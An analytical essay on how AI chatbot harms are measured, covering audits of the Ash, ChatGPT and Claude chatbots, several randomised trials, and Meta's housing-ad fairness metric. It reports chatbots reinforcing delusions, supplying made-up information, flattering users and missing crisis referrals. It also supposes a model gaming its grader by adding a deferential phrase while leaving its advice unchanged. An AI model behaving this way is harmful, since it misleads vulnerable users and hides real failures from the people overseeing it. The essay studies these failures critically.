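*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, from users who had consented. A model grader checked each conversation four times for suicide or self-harm risk. If the grader flagged a conversation that Ash's live safety classifier had not flagged, the researchers sent it to two clinical psychologists.

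In the first 10,000 conversations, a conversation qualified for review if it was flagged in at least one of four passes. The psychologists read 276 and found real signs of risk in 45, or 16%. In the second 10,000, the researchers required at least three flags. The psychologists read 68 and found real signs in 35, or 51%. The stricter rule wasted much less of their time but left conversations with only one or two flags unread.

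Among those 80 real cases, Ash failed to offer crisis resources in three, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the only clue was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. The three failures are 0.015% of all conversations, a rate that Stamatis and colleagues rightly call a lower bound, because nobody read the roughly 19,200 conversations below the grader's threshold. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

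OpenAI doesn't say how it samples conversations for review, and it may have little capacity to read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

### Did the responses improve?

OpenAI published the October rates along with results for an updated version of GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT. It claimed that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. The evidence came from two sets of automated measurements and from clinicians, who used a different baseline.

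| Fall in undesired responses | Live traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Hard offline tests, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% (from 73% of responses to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

Operators can also cope with rarity by using hard offline tests. They write or collect a thousand unusual conversations and run every new model on the same set. The result is precise, but it doesn't describe live traffic. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. The old model was therefore bound to score badly, and part of the new model's improvement may reflect that choice. A fairer test would also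 include cases that the old model handled well, to see whether the new one had become worse at them.

The tests of Ash show that offline failure rates can be only loosely related to live ones. Stamatis and colleagues found harmful content in 0.4% of Ash's replies to a published set of prompts on suicide and self-harm. The rate rose to 10% when the simulated user added that the request was for a presentation. Both figures are far above the 0.015% from real conversations, but they measure harmful content, while the live audit measured missing crisis resources. The tests also ran without the separate safety classifier.

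The live figures matter most but are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI gives only the relative fall. A 65% drop could mean that undesired responses fell from 40% to 14% of sensitive conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%. If 1.2 million people each had one such conversation a week, the first case would leave 168,000 undesired responses a week and the second 8,400. OpenAI also compared results before and after the new model instead of running a randomised test. Around the same time, it rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models and expanded access to crisis hotlines. It credits the fall in undesired responses about suicide and self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model.

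The denominator is also incomplete, because OpenAI can only grade responses in conversations that its detector finds. If the detector and the chatbot both miss indirect hints of distress, the calculation leaves out the worst failures. The failure rate could therefore fall by 65% among recognisable cases without changing among the rest.

The clinicians' review is a partial check on this because it doesn't rely on a model grader. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than with GPT-4o. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability.

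Whether 71% to 77% agreement between clinicians is good depends on how often they would agree by chance. If each clinician called half the responses undesirable at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time, and 71% to 77% would be much better than chance. If each called 20% undesirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and the same figures would be barely better than chance. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of responses that clinicians called undesirable.

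Random disagreement mostly makes a difference between two models look smaller than it is, so the improvement is probably real. The disagreement matters more for the standard used to score the models. When about a quarter of expert judgments conflict, a score of 92% "compliant" means compliance with OpenAI's written definition of good care, and many clinicians would have defined it differently. The two psychologists in the Ash audit agreed on 97% of cases, but their task was easier. They judged whether a conversation contained signs of risk and whether the user had received crisis resources, not whether the reply was good.

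The update may have made the model slightly less accurate. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. Nothing shows that the mental-health training caused these changes, but a team that watched only the mental-health scores would have missed them.

### What outsiders have been able to check

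OpenAI's estimate is good evidence that the number of people involved is large. Even the lowest of the rates worked out above, 0.02%, would mean 160,000 people a week. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress, since many people presumably had symptoms before they opened the app. Testing that would require following people over time, ideally with a comparison group. The estimate also can't show a trend yet, because there is only one set of figures and OpenAI says later ones may not be comparable.

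Outsiders can't repeat the count without access to the conversations. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames the knowledge gap largely on the "intentional opacity" of the big technology companies. That seems a little harsh on this announcement, since OpenAI was not obviously obliged to make it, but the complaint about missing data is fair.

Outsiders can test how the models respond, and the results support OpenAI's claim of progress. The MIT Media Lab's copy of the New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that a lab at MIT found the new model significantly better in simulated crises. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test, with over 50,000 simulated conversations and 77 variants of models from several companies. The newest models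 reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models including GPT-4o.

The remaining failures fit the worry about blind spots, as models were still willing to help with creative writing or farewell notes when the details suggested that the user was suicidal. "Models aren't great at detecting that," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic, which improves the test of responses but doesn't provide an independent count of real emergencies.

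The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, published a harsher assessment in October 2026. ChatGPT can notify parents who link their account to their teenager's when it detects a serious risk. In the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering any alerts. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered them. ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought were needed. The tests triggered two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

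OpenAI disputes the findings. A spokesperson said that alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that most of the tests may have finished before then (Reuters, cited by the Chinese news site Ifeng [凤凰网], *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none received a timely alert. The delay could explain many of the missing alerts but not the missed referrals, which depend on the chatbot's replies, not on linked accounts.

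Parental alerts also need a more accurate detector than a published rate does, because an operator can correct the rate for false alarms but can't correct an individual message to a parent. At 39% precision, about six in ten alerts would be wrong. Waiting for several weeks of evidence would presumably make alerts more accurate, but they would then come too late for a teenager in immediate danger. OpenAI hasn't published the precision or sensitivity of its alerts, so parents can't tell whether it has favored avoiding false alarms or catching more emergencies.

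The same news report gives a figure that OpenAI cited as a sign of success. In conversations where teenagers saw a reminder to take a break, nearly half paused or ended the chat within five minutes. It is hard to know whether the reminder had any effect without knowing what share of similar conversations end within five minutes anyway.

### Carrying warning signs from one conversation to the next

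Some risks only become visible across several conversations. For example, someone might talk about wanting to die on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question about medicines on Thursday. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced "safety summaries" to address this. A specially trained model writes a short factual note about the earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern.

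OpenAI tested this by measuring how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated cases. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, did so 39% more often in cases of suicide and self-harm and 52% more often in cases where the user might harm someone else. Within long single conversations, the increases were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. These gains presumably came more from new training on context than from the summaries, since a single conversation already contains its history. OpenAI again does not report the starting rates.

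The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score deserves more attention than it got, because it could mean that most notes contain trivial errors or that a minority are badly wrong. A wrong note could make ChatGPT treat someone as a danger in unrelated conversations.

OpenAI also checked whether the added context made ordinary conversations worse, and found "no meaningful user preference" between responses with and without it. This is the most direct evidence in the ChatGPT case on whether safety measures reduce user satisfaction, and it is encouraging. The added context improved responses in dangerous situations, apparently without making everyday chats less satisfying, whereas training a chatbot at Meta to earn more hearts lowered its safety scores.

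The finding of "no meaningful preference" is more encouraging if the test was large, but OpenAI doesn't give its size. The margin of error on the share of people who prefer one version is about ten percentage points either way with 100 side-by-side comparisons, and about one point with 10,000.

The test also used ordinary chats, where a conflict between safety and satisfaction was least likely to appear. Safety summaries are most likely to annoy people in sensitive conversations who now get a refusal, particularly those the system has misjudged, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. Suppose the summaries change responses for 0.15% of users, and all of them go from satisfied to dissatisfied. Overall satisfaction would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, which a test of ordinary chats would almost certainly miss. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to compare satisfaction among users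 who have a note, and have people read enough of their conversations to separate those who were in danger from those who never were.

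## Harms that appear late: user ratings and loss of autonomy in Claude conversations

A suicidal user often gives some sign of distress during the conversation, even if it is hard to detect. Other harms appear only after the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a partner is manipulative, and leaves the partner because of the answer, may take months to decide that this was a mistake and may never tell the chatbot.

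In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team calls the harm disempowerment, and considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values.

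### Measuring potential instead of harm

The study has three measures, each graded as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- **Potential distortion of beliefs.** The conversation could leave the user with a false picture of the world. In a mild case, Claude lets a small factual error pass. In a severe one, it confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
- **Potential distortion of value judgments.** The user hands moral judgments over to Claude. This ranges from occasionally asking for its opinion to relying on it systematically to decide what is right.
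- **Potential distortion of actions.** The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. A mild case is "should I send this now?" and a severe one is leaving many decisions, in several areas of life, to Claude.

These measure potential harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or what they did next. For example, a break-up message that Claude drafts may be exactly what the user wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could therefore override the patient's wishes, though most doctors presumably don't.

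But the measures can also count good advice as disempowering. In a related test of single replies, an exhausted user who had a deadline and hadn't eaten by 1 p.m. asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply told the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other also advised eating first, but left the decision to the user. The researchers present the first as the disempowering reply, though many people would prefer it and be no worse off.

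### Grading 1.5 million conversations

The conversations were a random sample of consumer traffic from 12 to 19 December 2025. The analysis had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as pure coding help, and those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on the three measures. It also graded four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it looked for markers of actual harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.
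3. The same model wrote a short description of what Claude and the user had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster.

To validate the grading, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because on a four-level scale a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the right answer was "severe". The researchers also ran both models on 5,000 conversations and found that the screening model dropped about 12% of those that Opus graded moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures.

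Fifty conversations are far too few to establish the false-alarm rate for something this rare, so nobody can correct the results for false alarms. The study's narrow confidence intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the grader. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### How Clio protects privacy, and what it hides

The clustering method comes from Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes four layers of privacy protection. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system then discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The model that summarises each cluster is also instructed to omit private information. Another model reads the cluster summaries and removes any that still contain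 private information.

Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final clusters. They don't offer a mathematical guarantee, because standard methods such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might be extracted from such summaries, so the protection is probably good but not complete.

Protecting privacy limits what the analysts can learn. They can't open a conversation to see whether Claude's advice was reasonable in context. The quotations in the cluster summaries are illustrative, not verbatim, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that summaries sometimes departed from the transcripts. The summaries can also omit rare patterns: with a minimum cluster size of 50 conversations, an example that *CLIOPATRA* gives, a sample of 1.5 million conversations would produce no summary of any pattern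 rarer than about one in 30,000. The headline rates don't have this problem, because they come from grading individual conversations before the clustering.

The study's most serious limitation for detecting delayed harm is that it treats each conversation separately, so it can't connect a user who asked for advice on Monday with the same user who came back upset on Friday in a new chat. This limitation is partly a choice about which uses are acceptable. Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic runs Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

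### How common the warning signs were

The table combines the study's figures with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Conversations with markers of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

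At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs would mean 76,000 conversations daily.

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, as did roughly 5% of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, the rate was below 1%. An operator that tracked only the overall rate would therefore see it fall if more programmers signed up, even if the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

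Markers of actual harm appeared in about 720 conversations for beliefs and 270 for actions. In the conversations about beliefs, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, among other things, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief. In those about actions, people regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Claude had seldom pushed these users towards anything, and had mostly supplied verdicts and scripts they asked for.

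These rates are probably too low, because they include only consequences that users mention in the same conversation. Markers appeared in only about 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions. People act on chatbot advice far more often than that. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked participants two to three weeks after a conversation with GPT-4o whether they had followed its advice, and 75.6% said they had. Most of that advice was presumably harmless, so the true rate of harm could be anywhere from slightly to far above 0.018%.

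### Ratings before and after the user acts

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares it with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues graded 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for loss of autonomy had a higher thumbs-up rate than this average on all three measures.

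In conversations with markers of actual harm, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, while users who had acted against their own values gave substantially fewer. The simplest explanation is that users rate a conversation based on what they know at the time. A well-written message to an ex-partner looks good before it is sent, and the sender learns how good it was from the reply. A user who has adopted a false belief thinks it is true, so they may never want to change their rating.

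I would be wrong to read too much into the low ratings, however, since they are partly built into the method.

 

The markers of distorted action often include expressions of regret, so the method selects unhappy users and leaves out people who sent Claude's message and were glad they did. Ratings were also low in conversations with markers of distorted value judgments, but the researchers found no confirmed example of these when they developed the classifier, so that result deserves little weight.

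The high ratings may also partly reflect timing, because both ratings and distortion potential rose during the period. Suppose flagged conversations made up 2% of the sample each month until May 2025 and 6% from June. Thumbs-up rates averaged 77.8% in the earlier months and 82.9% in the later ones. Even if users rated flagged conversations exactly like the others in the same month, the flagged ones would average 81.1% over the whole period, more than a point above the overall figure. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, but they don't describe a check by month. The randomised experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues don't have this problem, and their results are consistent with the high ratings.

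Higher ratings matter most when a company uses them as a training reward, as OpenAI did before ChatGPT's April 2025 update. Anthropic's researchers tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The result is better than raw ratings would suggest, but it also means ordinary training wouldn't remove the problem.

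The best time to ask users to rate advice is after they have acted on it. A chatbot that has drafted a difficult message could ask a few days later whether the user sent it and would send it again. For a career change, the right delay might be a year. Waiting doesn't help with a user's false beliefs unless something has corrected them, so an operator has to check the chatbot's claims against reliable sources instead of asking the user.

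Surveys sent later also get fewer replies. Suppose 1,000 people follow some advice and 100 regret it. If 10% of those with regrets reply to the survey and 30% of the others do, the operator receives 280 replies and measures regret at 3.6% instead of 10%. If people with regrets are more likely to reply than the others, the survey overestimates regret.

### Why nobody can explain the rising trend

In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe distortion potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The rates stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

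The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it built up over several months, whereas a change caused only by a new model should appear almost at once. Personal topics also became more common, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rates went up within those topics too.

Several explanations remain. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. Better models may also have given users fewer plain failures to complain about, so other conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

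The monthly ratings give a rough idea of how large this last effect could be. The thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If 757 of 1,000 rated conversations had a thumbs-up, removing complaints until the rate reached 83.7% would leave 904 conversations. If 50 were flagged at the start and all of them remained, the flagged share would rise from 5% to 5.5%. The effect is therefore probably too small to account for a sharp increase.

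Different data could separate these explanations. Replaying the same opening messages to old and new models would isolate changes in the model, and randomly assigning users to models during a launch would do so under real conditions. Anthropic could also grade a random sample of all traffic each month and keep only the counts. The results would then not depend on which users choose to leave a rating, and Anthropic would not have to store conversations for longer.

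### When an early sign stands in for a late outcome

A surrogate measure is an early sign used in place of an outcome that arrives too late. Thumbs-up ratings are a surrogate for whether Claude improved someone's life. The thumbs-up rate rose eight points during the same year that distortion potential rose, so a team watching only ratings would have seen steady progress.

A surrogate can mislead even if it predicts the outcome well among existing users. Suppose each extra point of satisfaction goes with 0.01 standard deviations (SD) of extra well-being. A redesign that makes the chatbot warmer raises satisfaction by seven points, so the team expects well-being to rise by 0.07 SD. But suppose the redesign also leads people to spend less time with friends, which lowers their well-being by 0.10 SD. Even if the expected gain is real, well-being falls by 0.03 SD overall. The team's correlation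 was correct, but it came from users who hadn't experienced the redesign.

Distortion potential is itself a surrogate measure, and a company could improve its score without helping anyone. Sharma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained against this grader might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

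Testing a surrogate means changing the chatbot for randomly chosen people, then measuring both the early sign and the late outcome.

### Trials that followed people for weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

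The differences between the groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people with either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people using text, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. Personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 points but lowered emotional dependence. The adjustment could distort the comparison between voice and text, because the voices themselves led people to spend more time chatting.

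In the trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, and becoming lonelier may have led some of them to chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) answered a narrower question by comparing three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health.

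*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that is more useful for judging surrogates. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an open model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They set the warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished the trial. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

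| Measure | When | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was (0–100) | First conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging it was (0–100) | Twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | Average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Average over the month | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | End of the month | +5.8 points |
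| Emotional health | End of the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | End of the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

An A/B test based on first impressions would have favoured the warmer versions and overstated their lasting appeal almost threefold. Return visits might have been even more misleading, since people's wish for AI companionship grew while their enjoyment declined. Neither measure would have shown that a month of use had no detectable health benefit.

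In the same trial, Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics. In the first session, those assigned emotional topics rated the model 3.9 points more likeable, but after four weeks their emotional health was 0.06 SD worse than that of the politics group. The difference is tiny, and a comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics helped, not that talking about feelings did harm. Still, a team choosing between the two by first-session ratings would have picked emotional topics, the option with the slightly worse outcome.

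Early measures can also be too pessimistic. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 2,302 people had one 20-minute conversation, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about hobbies. Those who received personal advice felt worse at first than the control group, but the two groups did not differ two to three weeks later.

A comparison group matters even when studying a single feature. In Google DeepMind's trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had information from a survey, and a third had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. A company that launched a memory feature and only compared its users before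 and after would probably have credited the feature with some of the effect of repeated use.

None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks, and harms such as a lost friendship can take longer to appear. But longer studies tend to lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and only 439 replied when contacted again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but the study didn't randomly assign participants, and its statistical correction for dropouts depends on assumptions about the people who left.

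A chatbot company could do better by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version for a year, then surveying that group and a group using the new version. Detecting a difference of 0.06 SD with 80% probability takes about 4,400 replies per group. If 37% of people reply, as in the Character.AI study, the company would need to invite roughly 12,000 people per group, a tiny fraction of any major chatbot's users. Dropout is a harder problem, because people may leave the two groups for different reasons, particularly if one version makes them more attached to the product.

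## Meta's housing ads: a fairness metric under court supervision

People can't give feedback on a housing ad they never see, so user feedback can't show that an ad system isn't reaching them. The evidence is in totals over thousands of views, which may show that one group sees the ad less often than its size would suggest. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in a court-approved settlement to measure these totals for housing ads and keep most of them within fixed limits.

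Meta's ad delivery system fits the definition of an agent fairly well. An advertiser sets a budget and describes an audience, and the system decides who in that audience sees the ad and how much to bid for each view. It looks for people likely to respond, which can skew the audience even when the advertiser excludes nobody.

The settlement came nearly six years after ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but stopped using a tool that aimed housing ads at people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. That sum was trivial for Meta, and the more important obligation was to build a Variance Reduction System, which would correct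 skewed delivery while an ad was still running. When the two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

### Changing who sees an ad while it runs

Whenever Meta has a chance to show someone an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

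total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and its strongest rival has a total value of 0.20. If a user's predicted click rate is 2%, the housing ad's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 and it wins, but at 1% its value falls to 0.15 and it loses. If Meta's models predict lower click rates for one group, that group will see the ad less often, although nobody chose that outcome.

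The Variance Reduction System applies a multiplier to the bid. Raising the bid by 60% for the second user lifts the total to 0.21, which wins, while cutting it by 30% for the first user lowers the total to 0.19, which loses. A machine-learning module raises or lowers the bid based on the latest measurement of the ad's audience and a numerical summary of the person who might see it. The module doesn't receive anyone's sex or race, so it presumably relies on patterns in the summary that correlate with them. Advertisers don't see the multiplier or its effect on their costs.

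### The metric, step by step

The measurement has five steps:

1. Find the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta uses a sample, normally of 6,000 people.
2. Work out the make-up of this audience, weighting each person by the number of ads they saw in those 30 days. A group's share of the total is its eligible ratio.
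3. Work out the make-up of the audience that saw the ad. A group's share of the ad's impressions (the number of times Meta showed it) is its delivery ratio.
4. Add up the differences between the two ratios, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the result. The settlement calls this distance "variance", though it isn't the variance that statisticians use.
5. Calculate coverage, the share of housing ads whose distance is at most 10%, and the share whose distance is at most 5%.

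Here is one ad with invented numbers.

| Group | People in sample | Ads each saw in 30 days | Eligible ratio | Impressions of this ad | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,200 | 500 | 30% | 400 | 20% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 1,000 | 400 | 20% | 360 | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 3,000 | 300 | 45% | 1,140 | 57% | 12 points |
| Other | 800 | 125 | 5% | 100 | 5% | 0 points |

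The distance is ½ × (10 + 2 + 12 + 0) = 12%, so 240 of the 2,000 impressions would have to go to different groups for the ratios to match. The ad exceeds both limits. Moving 40 impressions from White to Black users would bring the distance down to 10%, and moving 140 would bring it to 5%.

The correction has to start early. If the system detected this skew after 1,000 impressions and delivered the other 1,000 in perfect proportion, the final distance would still be 6%. In the tests by Imana and colleagues, the system began to take effect after a few hours, which is fast enough for a campaign of several weeks but is a good part of a one-day campaign.

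The weighting in step 2 counts groups less if they saw fewer ads. In the example, the "Other" group makes up 13% of the people but only 5% of the baseline. This is reasonable if its members rarely open the app, because Meta can't show them many ads. But if the delivery system showed them fewer ads than it could have, the baseline would build that shortfall into the target.

The metric is a version of the equal-shares test, and it suits ad delivery because nobody knows who ought to have seen an ad for a flat. Without knowing that, an operator can't compare how often the system wrongly passes over members of each group. The operator can calculate shares from only a count of impressions and an estimate of each group's size, which are both available while the ad is running.

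The metric is convenient, but it does not measure what happens after the ad appears. A perfectly balanced audience may include nobody who is looking for a flat, or the landlord may turn away every Black applicant. The metric also takes the advertiser's chosen audience as given, so if an advertiser targets a mostly White area, a mostly White audience gets a perfect score. The settlement addresses this separately by restricting the targeting options for housing ads.

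### Estimating race without recording it

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but doesn't record their race, so it estimates race from surname and ZIP code using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to each racial group, then multiplies each probability by the share of that group's national population living in the ZIP code area.

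Suppose 50% of people with a certain surname are White, 40% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. A person with that surname lives in a ZIP code that is home to one in 10,000 of the country's White people, four in 10,000 of its Black people and one in 10,000 of everyone else. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its share living in the ZIP code gives results in the ratio 0.5 to 1.6 to 0.1, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or 73%. Meta assigns people to their most likely group using a cutoff of 50%, so it counts this person as Black.

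Some of these guesses are wrong, and the errors tend to make an ad look fairer than it is. If there are only two groups, and the method correctly labels 80% of Black users and 90% of White users, every difference between two measured shares shrinks to 0.7 (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) of its true size, as with an imperfect model grader. A true difference of 12% would be measured as 8.4% and pass the 10% limit.

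This calculation assumes that errors are as common among people who saw the ad as in the whole eligible audience, which may not be true. A Black resident of a mostly White area is easier to mislabel, and the delivery system may also treat that person differently from other Black users. Imana and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits that ignore such errors can underestimate disparities.

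Meta also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about an individual from the totals. Noise can only increase the measured distance for an ad whose audience already matches perfectly, and Meta's evidence showed an increase on average. But noise also pushes some ads from just above a limit to just below it. If more ads sit just above the limit than just below it, noise raises coverage without any improvement in delivery.

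Imana and colleagues question whether the noise is necessary, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate of race. They also object that Meta didn't disclose the strength of the noise to the public or to its reviewer. But the reviewer's own report says that the 2023 agreement on targets defines the noise settings. The complaint about public disclosure is stronger, because an outsider who finds a skewed audience can't easily tell whether noise or real bias caused the skew.

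### What the reviewer checked

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was responsible for verifying Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays for its work, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse's fifth review, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024. The firm tested Meta's sampling, race estimates and calculations on synthetic data (invented users and ads). It then used totals that Meta supplied to recalculate the distance for each real housing ad.

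In these reports' tables, the column headed "VRS Compliance Metrics" contains the required coverage, not the coverage Meta achieved. In the table below, "achieved" is the figure that both Meta and Guidehouse calculated.

| Group and limit on distance | 300 or more impressions: required | Achieved | More than 1,000 impressions: required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
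| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test, and its results had improved since the first reporting period in 2023. Guidehouse found then that 77.2% of the larger ads met the 10% limit for estimated race, against a requirement of 72.2%. In mid-2024, about one in seven of the larger ads still exceeded that limit.

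Random variation partly justifies the looser targets for ads with fewer impressions. Suppose Meta showed ads without regard to sex to an audience that was half women, and each impression was independent. About 8% of ads with 300 impressions would still exceed the 5% limit, compared with fewer than 1% of ads with 1,000 impressions.

Meta's figures and Guidehouse's agreed to a tenth of a percentage point in every row, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations started from the same totals. Guidehouse had no data on individual users from the reporting period and, according to Imana and colleagues, ran no test ads. If Meta had miscounted impressions, Guidehouse would probably have missed the error.

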